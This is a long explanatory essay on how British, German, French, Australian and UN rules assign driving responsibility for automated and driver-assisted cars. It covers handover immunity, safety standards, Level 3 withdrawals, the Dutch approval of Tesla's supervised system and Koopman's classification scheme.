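The Act adds an offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state. A user-in-charge commits it if a competent and careful user would have seen the danger when switching the feature on. The user-in-charge must also stay within reach of the controls. Someone who climbs into the back seat while a motorway feature is driving can be jailed for up to two years, because the car then has neither a user-in-charge nor a licensed operator.

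Anyone who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. The car's own records should help. The United Nations regulation on lane keeping requires the car to record when the system goes on or off or issues a transition demand, but not where the car was. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended recording location as well, and 67 of the 85 respondents to that question agreed.

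Compensation works separately. The commissions kept the 2018 Act's arrangement, under which the insurer pays victims directly, so an injured pedestrian does not have to wait while the company and the regulator argue about the software.

### A speeding car at three moments

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 62 miles per hour and misses a sign for a temporary limit of 50. At 2:00:00 p.m. it issues a transition demand because the motorway is about to end, giving the person ten seconds to take over.

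| Time | What the person is doing | Who answers for the speeding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:59:00 | Reading | The company, to the regulator |
| 2:00:05 | Putting the book away | The company, to the regulator |
| 2:00:05 | Braking, having just taken the wheel | The company, if a careful and competent driver could not have slowed down sooner |
| 2:01:00 | Driving at 62 | The person, as an ordinary driver |
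| 2:01:00 | Still reading | The person, unless the car has broken the rules on failed handovers |

The person is a user-in-charge and has immunity one minute before the demand, and still does five seconds into it if they have not touched the controls. The authorisation rules must aim to keep the car driving safely and legally until the ten seconds are over.

A person who takes the wheel early, after four seconds, stops being a user-in-charge at that moment, six seconds before the immunity would have ended. Section 47 still protects them from the consequences of what the car did beforehand, as long as their own driving is careful and competent. They will not be guilty of speeding during the second or two it takes to brake from 62 to 50, but they will be if they are still doing 62 a minute later.

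If the person ignores the demand, their immunity ends after ten seconds, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats them as the driver even though they are still reading. But a car that meets its authorisation requirements should by then have dealt safely with the failed handover, probably by stopping. If it is still doing 62 at 2:01, it has probably breached those requirements, and if it has, the person is still immune. They need only produce enough evidence of a breach to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Somebody who ignores a transition demand may therefore be more likely to be charged with stopping on a motorway than with speeding.

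The line is very sharp when the person switches the feature on, but less so when the car hands back control. For the few seconds of the handover, a court may have to apply an ordinary standard and ask what a careful and competent driver would have done. The Act reduces this uncertainty by requiring rules under which the car gives a second signal when the time for taking over runs out.

### What counts as safe

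A critic could say that the commissions have only moved the vagueness. Drivers get a clear rule, but it depends on whether the car can drive "safely". The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines that as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard", and reasonable people can disagree about what is acceptable.

The Secretary of State applies this standard in advance, so drivers never have to. If the Secretary of State suspends an authorisation and a user-in-charge could not reasonably have known, the Act also preserves their immunity, so someone who is reading does not unknowingly commit an offence.

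The official still has a hard decision to make. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked which of three safety standards an automated car should meet. Of 89 respondents, 22 chose as safe as a competent and careful driver, 5 chose as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and 24 chose safer than the average driver. The other 38 wanted changes to these standards or something else. The Institute of Highway Engineers, for example, wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre, arguing that the industry had promised a large reduction.

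The choice of comparison matters because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers crash once per million miles, while the worst drivers cover a tenth of all miles and crash ten times as often. The average is then 1.9 crashes per million miles. An automated car that crashes 1.5 times per million miles crashes 21% less often than the average driver but 50% more often than a careful one. Replacing every driver with this car would save lives, but a careful driver who switched to it would be in more danger.

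The commissions concluded that this was a political choice and left it to ministers. Parliament settled part of it in section 2 of the 2024 Act, which requires the Secretary of State to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles. The statement must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles.

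The government's draft, published in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation*, proposed that automated vehicles should match such drivers but need not be safer. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard that it could measure, and that a stricter British rule would delay new vehicles and depart from a proposed United Nations regulation that uses the same benchmark as the draft. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard unambitious for a machine that does not get tired or drunk.

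Most of the draft's ten principles describe good driving. A self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. It should interact safely with emergency services and the road users most at risk, and drive itself only within the limits of its design. The overall improvement in road safety should not come at the expense of a particular group, such as cyclists.

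None of the principles contains a number. The Department for Transport considered requiring, for example, a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but decided that early British fleets would be too small to provide the evidence. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that careful drivers cause one fatal crash every 200 million miles. If an automated fleet were exactly as dangerous, the probability that it would drive n miles without a fatal crash is about

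e^(−n / 200 million)

This falls to 5% when n is about 600 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive that far without a fatal crash before one could be 95% confident that it was no more dangerous than careful drivers. The Waymo study that the department cites covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers had. Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles, but a company applying to put its first cars on British roads may have driven hardly any miles.

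Without a number, the department has to assume that cars which behave like careful drivers in tests will also crash as rarely as careful drivers do. This is plausible, but software could drive well on a test route and still make a rare mistake that no attentive human would make. The Act requires the Secretary of State to assess the performance of authorised vehicles and publish a report every year, but by then people will already have been relying on the authorisation.

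The draft says little about the line itself. The department regards the ability to drive without human monitoring as implicit in the principles. Leaving it implicit probably makes no legal difference, because section 1 of the Act already requires that ability. The draft also leaves the safety of handovers to other rules. This omission matters more, because the official deciding whether a feature is safe will need to judge how long people take to put down a book and start driving, and the Act requires only that the handover period be "long enough".

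### How far the Act is in force

Most of this scheme does not yet apply. Part 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which contains the self-driving test and the power to authorise vehicles, was still not in force in June 2026. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the Statement of Safety Principles, and the consultation on the draft closed only on 9 September 2026. Nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge until the first authorisation, so anyone at the wheel of a moving car is still its driver and must watch the road rather than read.

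A few parts of the Act are in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that the offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software since 1 January 2026. Restrictions on marketing terms take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

The biggest change so far came on 15 May 2026, when a permit scheme for automated taxis and buses opened. It allows trials without a driver, but no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the process by early September, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under the older rules for private hire cars. Software drives each car, but a licensed driver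 on board must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey. A Bloomberg reporter on one of the first rides described the driver's hands as hovering over the steering wheel.

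## The case for a middle category of drivers who may look away

Under the British scheme, a user-in-charge who hears a siren behind the car may keep reading. In Germany, a person using a comparable feature is still legally a driver and can break the law by missing something obvious. French law and an Australian proposal also place the user between a driver who must watch the road and a passenger who doesn't have to.

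### Degrees of attention

People who read in a moving car still hear sirens, feel the car lurch and smell smoke. The British scheme relies on this, because a transition demand works only if a reader notices a sound or a vibration. Both camps accept that people can notice things while looking away, but they disagree about whether the car has to produce the signal. A burst tyre shakes the whole car, and a siren is meant to reach people who are looking elsewhere. If a reader can respond to a buzzing seat, perhaps they can also respond to these.

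A middle category also suits the cars manufacturers have designed. Many respondents to the British consultation pointed out that companies were already building systems around a person who takes over on request, and thought the law should fit those systems. SAE's Level 3 requires slightly more of the user, who must also notice a few things without being prompted.

A middle category may also let cars reach the road sooner. Until Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017, a driver there who relied fully on such a system would have broken the general duty of constant caution. The change came three years before any United Nations rules for Level 3 existed. In Britain, nobody is likely to become a user-in-charge before 2027. Much of this gap comes from the parliamentary timetable, but a car is also easier to finish if it can leave some floods and ambulances to its driver.

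Finally, the person is a last safeguard. Let s be the share of emergency vehicles that the software fails to give way to, and h the share of those failures that the person notices and corrects. The share that still goes wrong is

s × (1 − h)

If s is 2% and h is 60%, this comes to 0.8%. A regulator can use the person's alertness to add safety or to allow earlier deployment, but can't count the same alertness toward both. It could require the software to reach 0.8% alone. The person's alertness would then reduce failures further, and even if h turned out to be only 20%, the failure rate would fall to 0.64%. Or the regulator could accept software that fails 2% of the time because people should catch most of the failures. The company could then launch sooner, but if h were really 20%, the failure rate would be 1.6%, twice what the regulator expected.

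### Four sets of duties

| Version | What the user must notice without an alert | How quickly they must act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE Level 3 | Evident vehicle failures, such as a burst tyre | No fixed time; the response must be appropriate |
| Germany | Obvious circumstances showing that the conditions for using the feature no longer hold | Without culpable delay |
| France | Orders from police and traffic officers; emergency vehicles | Immediately |
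| Australian proposal | Mechanical failure; emergency vehicles | Without undue delay |

After a burst tyre, SAE International expects the user to switch on the hazard lights and steer onto the nearest shoulder. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission replied that drivers tend to panic and brake hard, which is about the worst response, and that 612 people died in the United States in 2019 in incidents involving blow-outs. That figure excludes blow-outs that ended safely, so it does not measure how often drivers cope. The Commissions expected somebody looking up from another activity to do worse, and software to do better. If a company can program the car to stay on course and slow down gently, it has little reason to rely on a user who may be reading.

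The German duties are broader. Section 1b of the Road Traffic Act, as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe in *§§ 1*, lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls as long as they remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. The driver must take over when the system asks, or when they recognise, or must recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the feature no longer hold. Under section 1a, anyone who switches the feature on and uses it is a driver, even with their hands off the wheel.

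When the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, considered these rules in 2017, speakers gave important road signs and bad weather as examples of what might be obvious. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission objected that somebody who was not concentrating would probably miss a sign and also fail to notice that the car was disobeying it. This objection seems right for signs but is less convincing for a hailstorm, which someone reading in the car can hear on the roof.

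A court also has to interpret the word "obvious." In its evaluation of the 2017 law, in a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, the German government accepts that somebody has to judge in each case whether the driver complied. The permission to read is therefore subject to a standard. A driver who switches the feature on knows that they may look away, but not exactly what they will be at fault for missing.

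The duty is easier to defend when the driver has recognised the problem. A driver who looks up, sees floodwater ahead and realises that the car is outside its design conditions ought to act, and expecting this does not require them to watch the road. The British immunity has a gap here, because it still protects a user-in-charge who sees the water and goes back to their book. But actual knowledge is hard to prove, and a duty based on it gives people a small reason not to look up. Most of the British criticism applies to the other half of the German rule, which makes drivers responsible for problems they should have recognised.

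Germany has been simplifying its terms while keeping these duties. A government bill replaces the phrase "highly or fully automated" driving with "automated driving". The Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) records that the Bundestag passed the bill, with amendments, on 26 March 2026. Two months later, *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), still described both reasons for taking over.

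The French rules, in the text that France sent to the European Commission in December 2020, require the user to be able to take over immediately to obey an order to stop, follow a traffic officer's instructions, help an emergency vehicle get through or give way to one that has priority. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought it unrealistic to expect an immediate response from somebody who was not paying attention. They took the provision to be mainly about sirens, which a user might miss because of a hearing impairment or loud music. Orders to stop and officers' instructions look even harder to respond to, since an officer's raised hand makes no sound. A user who was reading could obey it only if the car drew their attention to it, in which case the car might as well issue a transition demand.

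Australia's National Transport Commission recommended in May 2021 that users "remain vigilant" for requests from the system, mechanical failures and emergency vehicles, and regain control without undue delay. This allows more time than the French wording. The British reply was that a court may struggle to decide what delay is "undue", which is a serious problem if the answer determines whether somebody is a criminal. Requiring users to be "vigilant" also fits poorly with allowing them to read. A person who took the requirement seriously would probably keep glancing at the mirrors, which is close to monitoring.

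Switzerland also bases a category on the handover. Its ordinance on automated driving, the *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (Schweizerischer Bundesrat, 2024), defines a "vehicle with takeover request" as one whose system informs the driver when it reaches its limits.

### Who gets the blame

A German proposal for vehicles with no driver gives some support to the British reformers' fear that such lists would simply reflect what the software could not handle. According to a Deutscher Bundestag paper, the Bundesrat wanted the law in 2021 to state that driverless vehicles must clear the road at once for blue lights and a siren, and must recognise and follow police signals. France assigns much the same events to the user. Because the vehicle would have to handle them when nobody is in the driver's seat, the French list seems to depend more on what software could do than on what readers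 are good at.

One could answer that software improves slowly, and that until it can deal with ambulances, a person who might hear the siren is better than nobody. Under the British alternative, the car would issue a transition demand rather than rely on the person to hear the siren. This is easier than it may seem, because a car with a microphone could recognise a siren and ask the person to take over without knowing where to pull over. Floods are harder, since a car that cannot detect deep water cannot warn anyone about it. A regulator would have to keep such a car off roads that flood, or refuse to authorise it.

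German civil law adds to the worry about blame. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the law presumes after a crash that the driver was at fault, and the driver has to prove that they took proper care. If they took over promptly when prompted, the car's records should help them. If the other side argues that the driver missed an obvious circumstance, the driver has to show that it was not obvious, or that they were ready to perceive it. This leaves drivers more exposed than the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, suggested when parliament debated the 2017 law. He said it was "obvious that liability lies with the producer" in automated mode, in remarks quoted by the DPMA, Germany's patent office.

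The car industry's counter-example was a small fire inside the car. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission answered that dealing with it is a job for any passenger, not part of driving. This reply works because it separates two responsibilities that the lists of duties combine. Everyone in a car should notice a fire if they can, but a duty to deal with it does not make them answerable for the steering. The case is harder when dealing with the fire means stopping the car. Under British law, a user who takes the wheel to pull over becomes the driver and is responsible for their own driving, while one who only gets the passengers ready and waits for the car to stop stays immune. So a user-in-charge in Britain should notice some things without an alert, but is not responsible for the car's driving if they fail to.

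### Where Level 3 ends

A law with a middle category needs an upper boundary as well as a lower one. The obvious candidate is the border between Levels 3 and 4, which depends on whether the system can always reach a minimal risk condition without help.

Suppose two cars each lose a sensor on a motorway, nobody responds to their alerts, and both stop in the middle lane with their hazard lights flashing. The first may be a Level 4 car that has worked as designed, because SAE's definition allows a minimal risk condition to be a stop in the vehicle's current path. The second may be a Level 3 car carrying out what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, which is also a controlled stop in the vehicle's path. Technically, failure mitigation happens only after the automated system has disengaged or a rare catastrophe has disabled it, but a lorry driver coming up behind would see no difference. Even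 a Level 4 car may have to resort to failure mitigation if, for example, it loses its backup power.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages quote German law's tighter definition of the minimal risk condition for driverless vehicles. The vehicle must stop in the safest place possible, switch on its hazard lights and take proper account of the traffic. It may therefore stop in the middle lane only if it has no safer option, such as an empty hard shoulder.

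German officials have disagreed about which levels of automation their middle category covers, which is awkward for a law that decides who may look away. The government's evaluation says that sections 1a and 1b cover Levels 3 and 4, while the research service says that they cover only SAE's Level 3. The disagreement may be partly about numbering, because the 2017 bill used an older German scale that ran from 0 to 4.

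### UN Regulation 157

Most of the requirements for Level 3 cars come from United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems. A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted it in June 2020, and SAE International's *The Navigator* describes it as the first rules directly governing Level 3 lane keeping. It covers roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised it to 130 km/h and allowed the car to change lanes.

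The car must keep checking that the person is in the driver's seat, wearing a seat belt and available to take over. It can check availability from signs such as blinking or head movements, and a sleeping person fails this check. To hand back control, the system issues a transition demand. If the person does not respond, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting to bring the car to a stop, but it can start at once if there is a severe fault. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, firm braking but well short of an emergency stop.

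At 60 km/h, a car that keeps its speed for the ten seconds covers 167 metres and needs another 35 to stop. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres and needs another 163 to stop, more than half a kilometre in total. A faster car therefore has to detect the end of its domain from much further away, which helps to explain why Level 3 started in traffic jams.

The regulation makes the person less important as a safeguard. A car that follows it checks that somebody is receptive, prompts them to take over, waits, and stops by itself if they don't respond. But it doesn't check whether they would notice anything other than its own signals, such as an ambulance. National laws that require the person to act without a prompt therefore rely on an ability that nobody has checked.

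The regulation's recording rules have a similar gap. The car must log its transition demands and any collision it detects, but the regulation does not specify which collisions the car must be able to detect. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission expected early systems to miss some collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. German law also requires the car to log its position. These records would not show whether a siren was audible inside the car or how hard it was raining.

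A study for Britain's standards body suggested that automated vehicles should also record what the software detected, how it classified each object and what it predicted the object would do next. Such a record could show that the car had identified an ambulance and failed to act. It would be less useful as evidence against a driver accused of missing one, because it would not show what the driver noticed.

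Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping. A broader United Nations regulation on automated driving systems was still a proposal in June 2026.

### Level 3 on the road

Few Level 3 cars have reached customers, and most of those features worked only at low speeds.

| Feature | Where | Top speed | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda Legend | Japan, from 2021 | 50 km/h | Honda leased 100 cars |
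| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Germany | 95 km/h | Mercedes dropped it in 2026 |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | United States, from late 2023 | 60 km/h | Mercedes dropped it in 2026 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany | 60 km/h | BMW left it out of the updated 7 Series |
| Stellantis STLA AutoDrive | Nowhere | Not applicable | Stellantis shelved it before launch |

Drive Pilot came closest to a general product. It was the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States, where Mercedes offered it on the S-Class and the electric EQS, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Carscoops reports that Mercedes later raised the German limit to 95 km/h, while the American limit stayed at 60 km/h pending further approval. Because even 95 km/h is slow for an autobahn, a driver who wanted to read usually had to stay among the lorries.

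Mercedes dropped the feature in January 2026. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. BMW did the same with the 7 Series. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that the company blamed weak demand but is still developing the technology.

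Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and other brands, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready for deployment. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company later shelved it because of cost, technical difficulties and doubts about demand.

China was moving ahead with Level 3 cars when the European companies pulled back. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the country's first two, a Changan for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and an Arcfox for certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. Both permits were for trials by fleet companies, not for private buyers.

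The European withdrawals are weak evidence against the middle category. The companies' reported reasons were cost, demand and narrow operating conditions, and none complained about the driver's duty to notice things. A stricter law would have required more of the software and probably made the cars even more expensive. But the withdrawals do weaken the claim that a middle category brings useful cars to the road sooner. Germany permitted such cars in 2017, and in May 2026 the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages found that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 had arrived there in significant numbers. According to the studies and companies they reviewed, the biggest obstacle was the lack of harmonised international rules, which kept manufacturers from selling the same system in enough countries to make it profitable. With so few cars in use, there is also very little experience to show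 whether people who are reading notice sirens and hailstorms.

WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is still working on a Level 3 system, which would let drivers look away at speeds up to 81 miles per hour (about 130 km/h). In the meantime, the company is introducing systems that will do far more of the driving than Drive Pilot did, but that drivers must supervise at all times. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes a hands-free motorway feature that already works at up to 130 km/h and is due in Germany at the end of 2026. A version for whole journeys, including junctions and city traffic, should follow in the first half of 2027.

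## The case for regulating supervised driving by degree

Most new cars sold in Europe have some kind of Level 2 system, according to *Drivers to be responsible for lane changes made by driver assistance systems* (2024), from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels. Level 3 cars are very rare. A law whose only threshold is whether the driver must monitor the road therefore applies its most careful rules to cars that hardly anyone owns.

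Drivers whose systems fall below the threshold learn little from it except that they are still driving. Regulation by degree would give manufacturers duties for these systems too, requiring stronger safeguards for a feature that turns left across traffic than for one that keeps a car in its motorway lane.

Better software may need stricter rules, because how closely a driver watches depends partly on how often the software goes wrong. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its driver, who has learned not to trust it, catches 95% of them. One mistake then goes uncaught every 20,000 miles. An update makes mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and catches only 40%. Now one goes uncaught about every 16,700 miles, so the car is slightly more dangerous than before. The update improves safety only if the driver still catches more than half of the remaining mistakes.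 These numbers are invented, and real drivers may not relax this much, but a regulator who tests only the software would miss the problem.

### UN Regulation 171

The main international rules for these cars are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024. UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum that writes many of the vehicle rules used in Europe and Japan. The United States and Canada do not apply them.

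Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems and treats them all as Level 2, however capable they are. Its introduction acknowledges that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and to supervise it less.

Within Level 2, systems that do more must meet more requirements. Any system must keep the car in its lane and adjust its speed for bends. One that changes lanes also needs sensors with enough range to the front, side and rear. On a road with cyclists and pedestrians, it may change lanes only if it can avoid putting them at risk of a collision. If the driver stops responding on a motorway, a system that proposes lane changes must also be able to change lanes towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder before stopping the car.

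In the original version, the driver commands each manoeuvre or confirms one the car has proposed, and must keep their hands on the wheel. The car checks for this and tracks the driver's gaze, or the position of their head if it cannot detect their eyes. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. A glance back at the road counts as a return to watching only if it lasts at least a fifth of a second, and the manufacturer must account for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods.

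If the driver looks away at more than 10 km/h, the car must respond within these times:

| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Ask the driver to look at the road | 69 m | 181 m |
| 8 | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 111 m | 289 m |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take over the steering immediately | 181 m | 469 m |
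| 18 | Start bringing itself to a stop | 250 m | 650 m |

The warning sequence for taking hands off the wheel is slower. The first request comes after five seconds, or ten if the driver is clearly watching the road, and a stronger one follows within ten seconds. If the car starts more than one of these emergency stops, the driver loses the feature until they restart the car.

Manufacturers may warn drivers sooner, but a driver in a city can cover 69 metres in the five seconds before the first request, far enough to pass a zebra crossing without seeing it. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, ETSC's automation specialist, Mütze (2024), calls the monitoring rules a step forward but objects that five seconds is 2.5 times the length considered safe. UNECE also acknowledges that the required monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is thinking about something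 else.

### Hands off the wheel

The original text left gaps for two later additions, which would let drivers take their hands off the wheel and let the car start manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation. Governments were cautious at first. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the forum voted 41 to 0 to delete stray references to the second addition while experts were still working on it, in case anyone misread the references as permission.

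The forum soon became less cautious. In June 2026 it adopted further amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) reports that they let a car decide to overtake on motorways and similar roads, and do so while the driver's hands are off the wheel. They also let it start its own manoeuvres in towns and on rural roads, including at junctions and roundabouts, but there the driver must keep their hands on the wheel.

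The amendments also tighten some duties. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists better detection of inattentive drivers, stricter requirements for keeping complex manoeuvres controllable, and a safety management system for each manufacturer. Manufacturers must report safety-critical events to the authorities. This is regulation by degree, since the car may do more only if its manufacturer meets stricter requirements.

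Delegates questioned the pace of the changes when a working party discussed them in January 2026. China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway asked something similar. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one. That explains why the text kept changing, but not whether the earlier versions were safe enough. The first version had been in force for only 16 months, and the chair of the working party was still inviting countries to send in safety data. Regulating in phases is much less appealing if regulators start a new phase before they know how the last one went.

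Norway also worried that the new permissions might bring assistance "too close to" automated driving. At the same meetings in June, the forum adopted the proposed broader regulation on automated driving systems. International rules now cover both assisted and automated cars, but a passenger on a motorway might struggle to tell which kind they were in.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a system that Tesla then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It can drive in towns, on country roads and on motorways. RDW describes it as a driver assistance system and says that a car using it is not self-driving.

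The approval rests on Regulation 171 for the parts of the system that fit its requirements. For the rest, Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which exempts new technology that existing rules do not accommodate. The manufacturer has to show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard presents the company's evidence, including collision rates in North America and test drives on fixed routes in six European cities. Ford used the same exemption for its hands-free motorway system.

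Tesla's system seems to need the exemption even under the newest rules. ETSC's letter to RDW, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), argued that the system goes beyond the June amendments, which were then awaiting adoption. Those amendments require hands on the wheel in towns, for example, whereas RDW lets Tesla drivers take theirs off.

RDW explains that drivers' hands must be free to take over immediately. Sensors check that their hands are free and their eyes are on the road. Drivers who seem inattentive get a series of warnings and have to show that they are paying attention. Those who keep ignoring the road temporarily lose use of the system. Drivers may not read a newspaper. These conditions are much stricter than those for a Level 3 car, whose driver may read, even though the Tesla handles many more kinds of road.

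RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 RDW test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres that test cars had driven in Europe using the system with data from recent Teslas without it. In mid-2026, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had since covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents".

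That is only about 600 kilometres per car, and RDW does not define a relevant incident. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that careful drivers cause one fatal crash every 200 million miles. An equally safe fleet would have a 93% chance of driving 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) without a fatal crash, and a fleet five times as dangerous would still have a 69% chance. The Dutch record is therefore reassuring about frequent, obvious failures but is weak evidence about rare, deadly ones. RDW has also softened its claim slightly, first describing the system as safer than other driver assistance systems and later as at least as safe.

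Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence. RDW cites commercial secrecy, and *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. RDW also does not treat the American version as comparable, because the software and the approval rules differ. This is reasonable up to a point, but it also weakens the North American collision rates on Tesla's dashboard as evidence for Europe.

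Speed shows both the promise and the difficulty of regulating by degree. Regulation 171 bars drivers from setting a default margin above the speed limit, but Tesla's system allowed up to 50%, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. ETSC complained that this function broke UN and EU rules. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in the margin to 10%, or 55 km/h in the same zone. RDW could accept this without changing anyone's legal status, since the person behind the wheel remained the driver. But the ban in Regulation 171 has no exception for small margins, apart from technical tolerances for things like inaccurate speedometers. If the exemption covers the remaining 10%, a company and an authority are now negotiating a limit that the regulation had clearly set.

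RDW has also asked Tesla to report monthly instead of annually. It is less clear who monitors the system in other countries. According to ETSC, when a Swiss delegate asked whether RDW would analyse the data for other countries that accept its approval, RDW replied that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there.

The approval applies only in the Netherlands unless other countries recognise it or the EU extends it to all members. Lithuania recognised it first and Estonia followed, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) reports that seven countries had recognised the approval by early October, including Belgium, Denmark and the Czech Republic.

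EU-wide approval needs the votes of 55% of member states, which means 15 of the 27. Under the EU's usual voting rule, those states must also contain 65% of its population, so large countries matter. Germany's transport minister has backed a quick approval, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting states to 12, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). The states had not voted by early December 2026, but ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date.

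### Koopman's alternative

Philip Koopman would start from what the human does instead of how much the machine can do. Warg and colleagues summarise the four classes in his scheme:

| Class | The human's role | The vehicle's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver assistance | A licensed driver drives | Provides safety features, support and convenience |
| Supervised automation | A licensed driver watches the road and handles whatever the vehicle was not designed for | Keeps its lane and controls its speed |
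| Autonomous operation | Nobody has to drive | Drives and is responsible for safety |
| Vehicle testing | A trained safety driver guards against dangerous behaviour and sometimes drives | May behave dangerously, because it is under test |

Koopman's testing class separates test drivers from customers, who can look alike under SAE's levels. An employee in a prototype and a customer in a Level 2 car may both sit with their hands near the wheel in case the software makes a mistake, but the employee is trained and expects trouble, while the customer may have had no training and little warning. A car that makes its own turns at junctions does not fit Koopman's supervised class, so the company would have to put trained drivers in it or take responsibility for the driving. The scheme has no separate class for someone who reads until the car asks for help.

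Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, is more accommodating towards advanced supervised cars, but places heavy duties on their makers. He argues that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. A driver whose car stops at only half of all stop signs will be ready to brake at every one, but almost nobody will be ready when a car that has stopped at 999 in a row drives through the thousandth. The driver is then likely to react slowly, perhaps too slowly, however many warnings the manual contains.

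Koopman derives from this a duty to manage attention. A driver monitoring system should help the driver stay alert as well as record when they stop watching. If attention lapses, the car should drive more cautiously and, if the driver does not recover, stop somewhere suitable. It should not operate for a driver who cannot supervise it, including a drunk driver. He mentions people who seem to buy these cars partly so that they can get home after drinking.

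He also wants the car to enforce its own operational design domain. A driver cannot be expected to judge when haze becomes fog, or when a lane marking is too faded for a camera, so the car should detect these limits and hand over in an orderly way. Limits left to the driver should be obvious. Koopman thinks a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows they must handle every light. He wants graduated rules for manufacturers, but a kind of bright line for drivers inside the supervised class, with each task clearly assigned to the person or the car.

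Koopman's approach to blame follows from the same view of attention. When someone attributes a crash to an inattentive driver, he would also ask whether the monitoring system detected the inattention and, if so, whether the car did anything to reduce the risk. Suppose a driver looks at a phone for six seconds and the car runs a stop sign and hits a cyclist. If the camera didn't detect the phone use, inadequate monitoring contributed to the crash. If the camera detected it but the car kept its speed, the response was inadequate. In either case the manufacturer's design is partly to blame, because drivers could be expected to look at their phones. Koopman also counts a sudden swerve or other failure as a design defect if an ordinary driver could not reasonably correct it.

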